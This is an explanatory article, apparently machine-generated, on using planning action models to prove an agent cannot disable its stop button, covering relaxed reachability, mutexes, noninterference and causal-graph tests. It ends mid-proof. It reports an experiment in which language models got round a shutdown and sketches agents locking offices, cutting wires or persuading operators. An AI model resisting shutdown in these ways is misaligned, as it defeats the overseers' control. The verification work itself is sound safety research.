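# Proving from an action model what an agent cannot change: relaxed reachability, mutexes and invariants

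## What it means to prove that an agent cannot change something

An action model lists the actions an agent can take, what must be true before it can take each one, and what each one changes. Automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, has relied on such models since the early 1970s. Engineers can also use an action model to prove that no sequence of its actions ever brings about a particular result.

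Suppose a robot has a stop button, and its engineers have listed every action the robot can take. Can they prove from the list alone that the robot can never disable the button?

This question reflects an old worry in AI safety. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. They call an agent corrigible if it is willing to let people correct it or shut it down, and doesn't try to prevent or cause either.

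Researchers disagree about how far actual systems resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence for catastrophic risk, since nothing harmful depended on the task and clearer instructions removed the behaviour in a follow-up with three models. A proof from an action model concerns what the agent could do if it tried, whatever it wants, so it does not depend on who is right.

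### The action model

The usual form of action model is named after STRIPS, a problem solver built at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, designed it to search for a sequence of operators that turns an initial description of the world into one from which a goal follows. These descriptions could contain any formula of first-order logic. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, recall that this made it hard to say exactly what an action meant. Later researchers restricted the language to plain facts.

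In the version that Fišer and Komenda (2018), in *Fact-Alternating Mutex Groups for Classical Planning*, set out, there is a finite set of facts, each true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, so any fact missing from the set is false. Every action *a* has three sets of facts:

- its preconditions, pre(*a*), which must all be true before the agent can take the action
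- its add effects, add(*a*), which the action makes true
- its delete effects, del(*a*), which the action makes false.

An action is applicable in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Taking it produces the successor state

*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old state minus the deletes plus the adds. Facts outside both lists keep their value. The definition has lasted: *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) uses the same one. Some researchers apply the adds before the deletes, which makes a difference only if an action adds and deletes the same fact, and Fišer and Komenda rule such actions out.

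A state is reachable if it is the starting state or if some sequence of actions, each applicable when it is taken, leads to it from the starting state. A fact is reachable if it is true in at least one reachable state, and a set of facts is reachable if all of them are true together in one reachable state. Two facts can each be reachable even when the pair is not.

### A robot, a hatch and a wire

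A robot moves between a lever and a wall panel. The wire from its stop button runs behind a hatch in the panel. Pulling the lever opens the hatch, but a spring shuts it when the robot walks from the lever to the panel. The robot has a tool that can cut the wire if the robot is at the panel while the hatch is open. The model has four facts (at-lever, at-panel, hatch-open and wire-cut) and four actions.

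| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| go-panel | at-lever | at-panel | at-lever, hatch-open |
| go-lever | at-panel | at-lever | at-panel |
| pull-lever | at-lever | hatch-open | nothing |
| cut-wire | at-panel, hatch-open | wire-cut | nothing |

In the starting state, {at-lever}, the robot stands at the lever, the hatch is shut and the wire is whole. The protected fact is the one whose change the engineers want to rule out. Here it is wire-cut, which starts false.

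With so few facts, anyone can work through the states by hand. Two actions are applicable at the start. Go-panel leads to {at-panel}, and pull-lever leads to {at-lever, hatch-open}. Following every applicable action from those two states turns up nothing new:

| Reachable state | Applicable actions and where they lead |
|---|---|
| {at-lever} | go-panel to {at-panel}; pull-lever to {at-lever, hatch-open} |
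| {at-panel} | go-lever to {at-lever} |
| {at-lever, hatch-open} | go-panel to {at-panel}; pull-lever changes nothing |

These three are all the reachable states, and wire-cut is in none of them. The robot can go to the panel and open the hatch any number of times, but it is never at the panel with the hatch open, so cut-wire is never applicable. The argument covers action sequences of any length. It also holds whatever the robot's goals are, because it covers every action the robot could take, not only those it would choose.

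A claim that something is unreachable is always about a particular list of actions and a particular starting state. If the hatch had no spring, go-panel would not delete hatch-open, and the robot could pull the lever, walk to the panel and cut the wire in three steps. If the robot started at the panel with the hatch already open, it could cut the wire as its first action. Blum and Furst (1997), in *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis*, give the simpler example that an object cannot be in two places at once. The rules for moving objects do not guarantee this by themselves, because an object that starts in two places can remain in two places.

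### Why listing the states does not scale

Four facts allow 2⁴ = 16 states, of which the robot can reach three. In general, *n* facts allow 2ⁿ states. Fišer and Komenda use a toy problem about a zookeeper feeding a gorilla, with six facts and so 64 states, and draw all eight reachable ones in a single figure. Larger problems soon have too many reachable states to draw. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) encodes the blocks world, a standard exercise in stacking blocks on a table, using *b*² + *b* facts and *b*³ − *b*² actions for *b* blocks. Ten blocks need 110 facts and 900 actions, which a computer can easily store, but 110 facts allow about 10³³ states. Most of those are impossible, such as states in which two blocks each rest on the other, but almost 59 million are sensible arrangements.

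A better exact method would not remove the difficulty in general, because Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and researchers generally assume that no algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

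The proof has two parts. Planning is in the class because a plan that visits the same state twice contains a loop, and cutting out the loops leaves a plan of fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A search can guess such a plan one action at a time while storing little more than the current state. Planning is also as hard as any problem in the class, because actions can simulate a computer. Bylander turns each step of a memory-limited Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, into three actions with at most two preconditions and two effects each. The goal is a single fact that becomes true exactly when the machine accepts its input. So deciding whether an agent can change one protected fact can be as hard as planning in general, even when the actions are about as simple as the robot's.

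Deciding whether a plan exists can be hard, but it is always possible when a model has finitely many facts, because the model then has finitely many states and an exhaustive search eventually ends. Erol and colleagues showed that no procedure can decide this in every case if the model's language has function symbols, which can build unlimited new terms from old ones. That holds even when no action deletes anything or has more than one precondition.

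*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) shows that the same limit applies in AI safety. No program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program eventually halts, so a general safety checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi gets a decidable question by checking only a fixed number of steps. A finite action model instead limits the facts and leaves the number of steps unlimited, and the analysis doesn't involve the agent's own program. For this to work, someone must be able to write the list. Nayebi doubts that people will in practice limit themselves to agents simple enough for the question to be decidable, and the doubt applies here too. The method suits a warehouse robot with a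 fixed set of commands much better than an agent that can write and run any code.

### Settling for a one-sided answer

Because answering the exact question takes so much computation, planning researchers often use tests that may fail to answer it. Such a test works with an over-approximation, a set of states that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. A state outside the set is certainly unreachable, so the test returns "unreachable". For a state inside the set, the test returns "undecided", because the state may or may not be reachable.

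The hatch example shows both results. There are twelve states in which the robot is in at most one place. They include every reachable state, but they also include {at-panel, hatch-open, wire-cut}, so this set leaves wire-cut undecided. In five of the twelve, the wire is also whole and the hatch is not open while the robot is at the panel. These five are the three reachable states and two impossible ones in which the robot is nowhere, with the hatch open or shut. None of the five contains wire-cut, so wire-cut is unreachable. The two impossible states don't affect this proof. An over-approximation can include many unreachable states and still prove what the engineers need, provided it excludes the states they are worried about.

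The main task is to show that a set contains every reachable state without listing those states. Two common devices are delete relaxation, which treats actions as if they never make a fact false, and mutexes, which are sets of facts that are never all true in the same reachable state. The planning graph of Blum and Furst uses mutexes. *Building a Planning Graph* (LaValle, 2020) explains that this graph has polynomial size, while the full graph of states may be exponential, but that it shows only which states may be reachable.

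An analysis is sound if it never calls a reachable fact unreachable. A program that answers "undecided" to everything is sound, so it also matters how often a sound analysis reaches a verdict. Blum and Furst report that their planner proved, without any search, that an unsolvable puzzle about a monkey and some bananas has no plan. This took 2.8 seconds on a workstation of the time. Their quick test does not detect that a blocks-world goal of A on B, B on C and C on A is impossible, because it looks only at pairs and any two of these facts are achievable together.

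An "undecided" result is not in itself a cause for alarm. To show that an agent can change a protected fact, someone has to produce a plan that changes it. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) uses planners and model checkers (programs that explore the behaviour of a formal system) to look for a plan that breaks a safety property. Such a plan is useful because engineers can read it and see what to repair. A search that runs out of time without finding one proves nothing. The two methods therefore work well together, since one looks for a proof and the other for a counterexample.

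### Fixed in the model and fixed in the world

The three-state table proves that no sequence of the four actions, begun in {at-lever}, makes wire-cut true. This is a mathematical statement about the action model. It is easy to confuse with the claim that the physical robot cannot cut the wire, which no table proves. To establish that claim, the engineers also need evidence that the action list covers everything the robot can do, that the model leaves out no effect that matters, and that the robot's actual starting state is {at-lever}.

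Each of these can fail in an ordinary way. The spring may wear out, so that the robot's real situation matches the altered model, in which three steps are enough. Or a technician may open the hatch for maintenance while the robot is at the panel, an event that none of the four actions represents. In both cases the proof is still correct, but the wire can be cut. Listing actions that the robot cannot perform does less harm. If wire-cut is unreachable with those actions in the model, it is also unreachable without them.

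Models often have gaps because people usually write them for a particular task. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes an agent that must push a box to a goal location as fast as possible. Its model may include only the features relevant to that task, so the agent pushes the box across a rug and dirties it. Soares and colleagues recall a stranger case from 2002, when Bird and Layzell used genetic algorithms, which breed designs by trial and selection, to evolve an electronic oscillator. One of the resulting designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A list of each component's purpose would hardly have included that use. Such omissions matter more when an agent is searching for ways around its stop button than when it is moving boxes, because it may try the very things the engineers forgot to list.

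Blum and Furst wanted a faster planner, and the tests were not designed to prove what an agent cannot change. Rintanen (2008), in *Planning Graphs and Propositional Clause-Learning*, treats their graphs as an upper bound on the reachable states and relates them to invariants, statements true in every reachable state, which planners use for efficiency. The mathematical results are well established and hold whatever the facts represent, including the state of a stop button. Using them to support a safety claim about a real agent is a proposal based on inference from the planning literature.

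The closest existing work does not prove what an agent cannot change. The 2018 verification study searches a given model for unsafe plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tests whether language models plan safely by adding a running count of triggered dangers to ordinary planning problems and setting a maximum that a plan must not exceed. An unreachability proof has to cover every possible plan, but this test evaluates only the plans that a language model produces.

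## Choosing the protected facts and stating the claim

"The robot cannot disable its stop button" is too vague for a program to check. The engineers first have to choose a fact, X, to represent what they want to protect, and then decide what "cannot change X" means. It can mean at least three things, and a model may satisfy one but not another.

| Claim | Meaning | Question for a tool |
|---|---|---|
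| Unreachability | X never becomes true (or never becomes false) | Does X have the unwanted value in any reachable state? |
| Constancy | X keeps its starting value, whichever that is | Does X have the other value in any reachable state? |
| No influence | People or outside events may change X, but nothing the agent does makes a difference to it | If two runs contain the same outside events, and only one contains the agent's actions, can X differ between them? |

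The right claim to prove about X depends on who should be able to change it. Nobody should cut the stop button's wire, so the claim for wire-cut is unreachability. For a speed limit that is high on some robots and low on others, the claim is constancy. For the button itself, the claim is no influence, because people must be able to press it and the robot should not affect whether they succeed.

### Reading the effect lists

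The quickest check is to look for X among the effects of every action. If X starts false and no action adds it, it stays false. If some action does add X, X may still stay false. In the hatch example, cut-wire adds wire-cut, but the robot can never use cut-wire.

In richer modelling languages, an action can change facts that it doesn't list among its effects. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for planning problems, which Helmert (2009) describes in *Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks*, allows axioms, which are rules that compute some facts from others. In the blocks world, for instance, two axioms work out which blocks are above which from the facts about which block rests directly on which. No action lists "above" as an effect, but any action that moves a block can change it. If X is a computed fact like this, the engineers also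 have to check the facts in its rules and, if any of those are computed, the facts in their rules too.

Reachability tests check whether a fact can become true, so a question about a fact becoming false must be rewritten. Suppose the engineers had described the wire with a fact, wire-whole, that starts true. They could add a complementary fact, wire-cut, that is true exactly when wire-whole is false. Every action that deletes wire-whole would then add wire-cut, and every action that adds wire-whole would delete wire-cut. Doing this for every fact in a model at most doubles the number of facts.

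With a single starting state, X is constant exactly when the value it doesn't have at the start is unreachable. If X starts false and never becomes true, it can never go from true to false either. If X is true in some possible starting states and false in others, the engineers have to check both whether X is reachable from the states where it starts false and whether its complement is reachable from the states where it starts true.

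Some variables have more than two values. Helmert's example is a parcel that can be in any of eleven places, including the vehicles that might be carrying it. For a switch with the settings run, pause and stop, constancy means that neither of the two settings other than the initial one is reachable.

Sometimes a technician is allowed to cut the wire and replace it, and the engineers only care that the robot never cuts it. They can make the robot's cutting action add a fact, robot-cut, that no action deletes, and then test whether robot-cut is reachable. The danger count in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* is similar.

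### When someone else presses the button

Effect lists are not enough to show that the agent has no influence. Suppose the stop button is on an office wall. The model has two facts, office-open and pressed, and only office-open is true at the start. The agent has one action, lock-office, which deletes office-open. An outside event, press, represents an operator trying to press the button. It makes pressed true if office-open holds and otherwise does nothing.

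No agent action mentions `pressed`, so the model passes the effect-list check. But the agent can still stop the operator from pressing the button by locking the office first.

Revealing this influence requires comparing two runs. If the operator tries the button and the agent does nothing, pressed becomes true. If the agent locks the office and the operator then does the same, pressed stays false. Checking which states are reachable isn't enough. Pressed is reachable, as it should be. The state in which the office is locked and pressed is false is also reachable, but that could be because nobody has tried the button yet.

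### Noninterference

Computer security researchers worked on this problem long before anyone connected it to stop buttons. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted to state precisely which users of a shared computer must not affect what other users see. They say that a group of users *G* does not interfere with another group *G′* if nothing *G* does affects what *G′* can see.

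To make this exact, let *w* be any sequence of commands from any users, and let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence with all of *G*'s commands struck out. Write *w*ᵤ for what user *u* sees after *w*. Then *G* does not interfere with *G′* if

*w*ᵤ = *P*(*w*)ᵤ for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*.

The same definition also applies to a set of commands instead of a group of users. Goguen and Meseguer's first example uses the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file. If these do not interfere with a user, they cannot change what that user reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, the user will always get the answer that it doesn't exist, whatever anyone has done with those commands.

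SRI, the research institute where they worked, says the idea has provided formal foundations for military security policies, which keep secrets from people without clearance. For the stop button, the agent takes the place of *G*, and the value of X takes the place of what the other users see. Applying the definition this way is an inference, but the mathematics does not change. The agent has no influence on X if removing its actions from any sequence of agent actions and outside events never changes X.

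If two runs each agree with the run in which the agent does nothing, they also agree with each other, so there is no need to compare them separately. Temporary changes also count as interference, because the sequence can stop at any point. For example, an agent interferes if it locks the office for a minute and then opens it again.

A statement that relates several runs of a system is called a hyperproperty. In *Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024) explain that the usual logics for describing single runs cannot express hyperproperties. A reachability test can still be used, even though it looks for a single sequence of actions.

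### Pairing the model with a copy

Running two copies of the model side by side solves this. In *Algorithmic Verification of Noninterference Properties*, van der Meyden and Zhang (2006) start both copies in the same state. An outside event changes both, while an action of the party under suspicion changes only the left one. After any sequence, the left copy is in the state the sequence leads to, and the right copy is in the state it would have led to without that party's actions. They prove that noninterference holds exactly when the other party cannot tell apart the two states in any reachable pair. Security researchers call this kind of construction self-composition.

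For the press example, two steps are enough to produce a difference:

| Step | True in the left copy (agent acts) | True in the right copy (agent idle) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | office-open | office-open |
| lock-office | nothing | office-open |
| press | nothing | office-open, pressed |

Pressed is now false on the left and true on the right, so the agent can influence it. The engineers can also see from the two steps what to repair. If they remove lock-office from the robot's abilities, the two copies always agree.

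To write this as an ordinary action model, the engineers add a second version of every fact for the right copy. They leave the agent's actions unchanged and give each event effects on both versions. They then check whether X can be true in one copy while its complement is true in the other. A test that looks at one fact at a time cannot check this directly, so they can add two artificial actions, one for each way the copies can disagree, that make a new fact called differ true. If differ is unreachable, the agent has no influence on X.

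Doubling the number of facts makes exhaustive search much slower. The running time van der Meyden and Zhang give for it grows with the square of the number of states, and *n* facts now allow 4ⁿ pairs instead of 2ⁿ states. A test whose running time depends on the number of facts is affected less, because that number only about doubles.

A planner can search the paired model for a counterexample, as Beutner and Finkbeiner do for security properties. Each planning state records the current states of two runs of the system, and the goal is to make the runs break the property. Any plan the planner finds corresponds to two actual runs.

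### Why events must always be able to occur

Van der Meyden and Zhang assume that any action can happen at any time. Most action models don't meet this assumption, so the paired test can give the wrong answer.

Suppose the engineers had made office-open a precondition of press, which seems the natural way to write it. The paired version of press would then need office-open in both copies. Once the agent locked the office, office-open would be false in the left copy, so the paired event could never occur again. Because the agent had blocked the event, the search would reach only four pairs of states, pressed would have the same value on both sides of each pair, and the agent would pass the test.

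Events therefore must have no preconditions. Whatever would have been a precondition becomes a condition on the effect, so press can always occur but sometimes changes nothing. We can think of an event as someone's attempt to do something.

Many planning tests accept only plain preconditions, so the engineers may need to split the paired event into four actions, one for each combination of office-open being true or false on the left and on the right. These cover every situation, so one of them is always applicable. An event with *k* separate conditions can split into up to 4ᵏ actions, so this method scales poorly.

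The agent's own actions can keep their preconditions, because these actions change only the left copy and an action the agent cannot take changes nothing.

### A cheaper test on the causal graph

Often the engineers can avoid the paired model. The causal graph of an action model shows which variables depend on which. *A Refined View of Causal Graphs and Component Sizes* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) defines it as having an arrow from *x* to *y* if some action that changes *y* has a precondition on *x*, or if some action changes both. The paper traces the definition to work by Knoblock in 1994 and the name to Williams and Nayak in 1997, who used such graphs in a planner for controlling spacecraft.

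Helmert (2006), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, treats conditions on effects like preconditions and points out two useful versions of the graph. The version that suits the present purpose leaves out arrows that exist only because an action changes both variables, so the variables upstream of X are the ones that matter for changing X. The test is to draw this graph with all the agent's actions and all the outside events, then mark every variable that an agent action changes. If neither X nor anything upstream of it is marked, the agent has no influence on X.

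This works because the two copies, run side by side, agree on X and everything upstream of it after every step. They start out agreeing on these variables, and the agent's actions change none of them. An event may change some, but how it changes them depends only on other variables in the same group, so it changes them identically in both copies. Security researchers call a relation that each step preserves in this way an unwinding relation. Van der Meyden and Zhang cite a classical theorem that one exists whenever noninterference holds, but the graph finds only the simplest ones.

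The test succeeds on Helmert's transport problem from 2009, in which three cars and a train carry two parcels. Loading a parcel requires a vehicle in the right place, so the graph has arrows from the vehicles to the parcels. Driving a vehicle doesn't depend on the parcels, so no arrows go from the parcels to the vehicles. If people do the driving and a robot only loads and unloads, the graph proves that the robot cannot influence where the vehicles are.

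In the press example there is an arrow from office-open to pressed, and lock-office changes office-open. The test therefore returns "undecided", and the paired model is needed to decide whether the agent can affect pressed. Here it can, but often the test will return "undecided" when the agent has no such influence. If lock-office needed a key that the agent could never get, for example, the arrow would still be there even though the agent could never lock the office. Goguen and Meseguer criticized the security methods of their time for the same weakness. Those methods traced every path along which information might flow, so people had to examine many cases that could not occur. One remedy is to delete the actions that a reachability test proves can never be used, and then redraw the graph.

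The test fails completely on some models. *The Fast Downward Planning System* notes that it is not uncommon for every variable in a planning problem to be upstream of every other. The blocks world comes close, because every block both affects and is affected by whether the robot's hand is empty.

### Starting states and other people

If operators may restart the robot wherever it is standing, every such position must count as a starting state. The engineers can fit many starting states into one model by adding a setup phase, in which special actions give the uncertain facts their values before the ordinary actions and events begin. In a paired model, the setup actions must change both copies, or the copies could differ before the agent has done anything.

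The model also needs to include what other people and machines do. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, call these exogenous events, which change the state much as actions do but are outside the decision maker's control. Blythe (1994), in *Planning with External Events*, writes them almost exactly like actions, with conditions that must hold and a fixed probability of occurring in each unit of time. An unreachability proof ignores the probabilities and includes any event that could happen. In effect, it assumes that events occur in whatever order suits the agent. For instance, adding the maintenance technician to the hatch model would make wire-cut reachable.

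The paired test instead assumes that people would try the same things whatever the agent did, since both copies receive the same events. This assumption is easier to miss. It is reasonable for a robot that can only lock doors, but much less so for an agent that can talk the operator out of pressing the button. To model this persuasion, the engineers could add a fact such as operator-worried, make the effect of press depend on it, and give the agent an action that deletes it. Both tests would then detect the influence, but only if someone thinks of adding the fact.

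A second robot might help the first, for example by holding the office door shut while the first turns the key. The engineers can test the two robots together, or test each one while treating the other's actions as outside events. By definition, the pair has no influence on X exactly when neither robot does, so both tests give the same result.

### Protecting the whole chain

A stop button is useful only if everything between it and the motors works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. A single protected fact is unlikely to capture all of these requirements.

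Suppose pressing the button sends a signal through the wire to a relay, which cuts power to the motors. An agent that cuts the wire has no influence on pressed, because the operator can still push the button. So the engineers should test the fact at the end of the chain, motors-off, and include the relay as an event that makes motors-off true if pressed holds and the wire is intact. An agent that can lock the office or cut the wire then fails the test, since either action can leave the motors running in the left copy when they have stopped in the right.

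If there is a backup wire and the agent can cut only one of the two, motors-off may never differ, so the agent passes the test even though it can remove the backup. To catch this, the engineers can add an event in which the other wire fails by itself. The test then finds the run in which the agent cuts one wire, the other fails and the button no longer works.

If the motors are off only in the right copy, the agent has prevented a shutdown, and if they are off only in the left copy, it has caused one. A corrigible agent should try to do neither, but a robot that switches itself off at the end of a job will fail a test that also forbids causing a shutdown. Engineers who want to allow that can test only for prevention.

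None of this works if the agent has to carry out the stop itself. If the motors stop only when the robot takes an action called shut-down, the robot can prevent a shutdown by not taking that action. The *Singapore Consensus* advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. In an action model, that means every link from the button to the motors is an outside event.

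### What an agent may not change

Much of the work on side effects concerns what an agent is permitted to change, rather than what it is able to change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows exactly what each action does, but it doesn't know which of these changes its user would mind.

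The robot divides the features of the world into free ones, which it knows it may change, locked ones, which it knows it may not, and unknown ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user tells it otherwise, and looks for the best plan that changes only free features. It can also ask the user one question about a small number of features. To choose the question, the algorithm first discards features that no best plan would change, whatever the user answered. It then picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the loss compared with having asked the best question. In 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive comparison, with less computation.

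The robot in this experiment could dirty the carpet at any moment. It stays off because its planning method excludes plans that cross the carpet, so the protection depends on the robot continuing to plan that way. The algorithm also never asks about one door, because opening it is never part of a best plan, but the robot might well open it if it had a different goal. A follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), looks for a way to find a safe plan, or prove that there isn't one, with as few questions as possible. Such a proof shows that the robot cannot do its job within the rules, not that it is unable to break them.

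The list of locked features is still a good source of facts to protect. Zhang and colleagues also mention that a designer could enforce the rules by removing the unsafe actions from the model. An unreachability test would then report that the carpet stays clean. That result would apply to the real robot only if something outside its control, such as a barrier or a hardware limit, stopped it from taking those actions.

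## Testing reachability with single facts and small sets of facts

Once the engineers have reduced their claim to a question about one fact, such as whether wire-cut can become true, they need a test that answers it without listing every state. The simplest test lists the single facts that might become true. A stronger test also lists the pairs that might be true together, and an even stronger one adds triples. Planning researchers call this family of tests *h*ᵐ, where *m* is the size of the largest sets listed. The *h* stands for heuristic, because planners use the same calculation to estimate how far away a goal is. An infinite estimate means no plan reaches the goal.

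### Ignoring what actions delete

The test for single facts, *h*¹, is called *h*max in many papers. It uses delete relaxation, in which actions never make a fact false, so the test only has to keep one growing set of facts that have become true.

Call the set of facts in the starting state *F*₀. Each round then adds whatever the available actions can add:

*F*ₖ₊₁ = *F*ₖ ∪ {all facts in add(*a*), for every action *a* with pre(*a*) ⊆ *F*ₖ}.

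The test stops when a round adds nothing new, because more rounds would not change the set. The set is then a fixpoint, and every fact outside it is unreachable.

After the agent takes *k* actions in the full model, where actions do delete facts, every true fact is in *F*ₖ. This holds for *k* = 0 by definition. If it holds after *k* actions, the next action's preconditions are in *F*ₖ because they are true in the current state, so everything the action adds is in *F*ₖ₊₁. Any other fact that is true after the action was true before it, so it was already in *F*ₖ. Repeating this step proves the claim for plans of any length. The test can leave out deletes because they only remove facts.

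The test is also fast, taking linear time once the model lists every action separately, as Helmert points out. The program gives each action a counter that starts at its number of preconditions. When a fact enters the set, the program lowers the counter of every action that requires it, and when a counter reaches zero, the program adds that action's add effects to the set. It handles each precondition and each add effect once, so doubling the length of the model roughly doubles the running time.

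On the hatch example, *h*¹ gives this:

| Layer | New facts | Actions that add them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at-lever | none (true at the start) |
| 1 | at-panel, hatch-open | go-panel, pull-lever |
| 2 | wire-cut | cut-wire |

Wire-cut appears at layer 2, so the result is "undecided". The robot can get to the panel and can open the hatch, but *h*¹ ignores that walking to the panel shuts the hatch again.

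*h*¹ does succeed when the agent can never obtain something it needs. If the engineers disconnected the lever, no action would add hatch-open, so cut-wire would never become available and *h*¹ would prove the wire safe. In logistics, a standard delivery planning problem, trucks cannot leave their own city and planes can land only at airports. Helmert reports that *h*¹ finds exactly the reachable facts there.

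### Planners already run this test

Engineers may not need to write any code for *h*¹, because their planner may already use it during grounding. Models in PDDL usually contain action templates, such as "drive truck T from L to L′", and most planners begin by grounding them, which means filling them in with actual objects. Filling them in every possible way creates a huge number of actions that the agent can never use, so Helmert's translator for the Fast Downward planner uses *h*¹ to create only those whose preconditions might all become true. In one logistics problem, over 90% of the actions that passed simpler checks were unreachable, and *h*¹ cut the total to 152,911.

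The translator writes the relaxed model as a program in Datalog, a simple logic-programming language. Its rules make an action applicable if all its preconditions are reachable, and make the action's add effects reachable if the action is applicable. The facts that follow from the starting state under these rules are the ones *h*¹ leaves undecided. Another rule covers the goal, and if the goal doesn't follow, the translator reports at once that the problem has no solution. Engineers can therefore make wire-cut the goal, run an ordinary planner and see whether it stops at this stage.

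Corrêa, Hecher and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Planning Tasks Using Tree Decompositions and Iterated Solving*, tried this translator on 862 problems that are hard to ground. It grounded 689 of them within 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory. The best method that lists all the actions grounded 808, and nearly all the remaining problems have at least 10¹³ actions, too many to store. But when the researchers computed only the reachable facts, existing logic-programming tools finished all 862. This result is of limited use to most planners, which also need the actions, but a safety test needs only the facts. *h*¹ is therefore practical on some models that planners cannot load. *Delete-Relaxation Heuristics for Lifted Classical Planning* (2021) also works directly from the templates, for models whose full list of actions would not fit in memory.

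### Graphplan's layers and mutexes

To prove that the robot cannot cut the wire, a test must take into account that at-panel and hatch-open are never true together. Graphplan, Blum and Furst's planner, does this with a planning graph, in which layers of facts alternate with layers of actions.

The first layer of facts, layer 0, is the starting state. The action layer after it contains every action whose preconditions are all in layer 0. It also contains a "no-op" for each fact, an artificial action that only keeps the fact true. The next layer of facts contains everything these actions add, and so on. Several actions can share a layer if the agent could take them in any order with the same result.

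Two actions in the same layer are mutex in either of these cases:

- **Interference:** one of them deletes a precondition or an add effect of the other.
- **Competing needs:** a precondition of one is mutex with a precondition of the other in the layer of facts before.

Two facts are mutex if every action that adds the first is mutex with every action that adds the second. If a single action adds both, they are not mutex. Graphplan leaves out any action that has two mutex preconditions.

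In the hatch example, only go-panel can produce at-panel in layer 1, and only pull-lever can produce hatch-open. Go-panel deletes at-lever, which pull-lever requires, so the two actions interfere, and at-panel and hatch-open are mutex. Cut-wire needs both at-panel and hatch-open, so it is not in the next action layer.

A mutex in one layer does not prove anything about later layers, because the agent may only need more time. In the model without the spring, the robot cannot pull the lever and walk to the panel in the same step, so at-panel and hatch-open are mutex in layer 1 there too. The mutex disappears in layer 2, because the robot can then walk over while the hatch stays open, and wire-cut follows in layer 3. An engineer who stopped at layer 1 would find the same mutex in both models and wrongly call the wire safe in the model without the spring.

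The engineers therefore have to extend the graph until two successive layers have the same facts and the same mutexes. From then on, every layer is identical, and Blum and Furst say the graph has "leveled off". Kvarnström explains in *Planning Graphs* (2018) why the graph always levels off. No-ops carry every fact forward, so facts never drop out. If two facts can be true together in one layer, the agent can do nothing and keep them both, so they cannot become mutex later. New facts may bring new mutexes, but each layer that differs from the one before makes at least one more fact or pair possible, and there are only finitely many facts and pairs.

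Only the mutexes that remain at the end are invariants. Rintanen describes invariants as the part of the graph's information that doesn't depend on time. With the spring in place, layer 2 is the same as layer 1. At-panel and hatch-open are still mutex, and wire-cut has not appeared, so wire-cut is unreachable.

### Keeping track of pairs

The *h*² test gives the same proof without building layers of actions. Haslum (2006), in *Admissible Heuristics for Automated Planning*, proved that Graphplan's estimate of the number of steps to a goal equals the *h*² estimate if both allow several actions per step. Taking one action at a time is simpler for an unreachability proof.

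The test treats a pair of facts as possible if both are true at the start. It also treats the pair as possible if some action meets all of these conditions:

- it adds at least one of the two facts
- it deletes neither of them
- its preconditions, together with whichever of the two facts it doesn't add, contain only facts and pairs that are already possible.

The same rule works for sets of any size. Suppose the agent wants a set of facts *c* to be true immediately after an action *a* that deletes none of them. Just before the action, these facts must be true:

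need(*c*, *a*) = (*c* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*).

The *h*ᵐ test counts a set *c* of at most *m* facts as possible if *c* is true at the start, or if some action *a* adds part of *c*, deletes none of it, and every subset of need(*c*, *a*) with at most *m* facts is possible. The program begins with the sets that are true at the start and applies the rule until nothing changes. It never adds two sets that could only come from each other, which is correct because neither could come first. If there could be several starting states, the program begins with every set of at most *m* facts that is true in at least one of them.

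The soundness proof for *h*¹ extends to this rule. Suppose *c* is true after some action *a*. Then *a* deleted no fact in *c*. If *a* also added no fact in *c*, then *c* was already true. Otherwise, everything in need(*c*, *a*) was true just before *a*, and so was every small subset of it. If the test had already marked all those subsets as possible, the rule now marks *c* as possible too.

Haslum notes that only *h*¹ ignores deletes, although people often describe the whole family that way. Deletes make no difference when facts are tested one at a time, because an action that adds a fact does not also delete it. With pairs, an action can add one fact and delete the other, as go-panel does.

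The *h*² proof for the hatch example takes three steps:

1. **At-lever and at-panel are mutex.** They are not both true at the start. Go-panel adds at-panel but deletes at-lever, and go-lever adds at-lever but deletes at-panel. No other action adds either fact.
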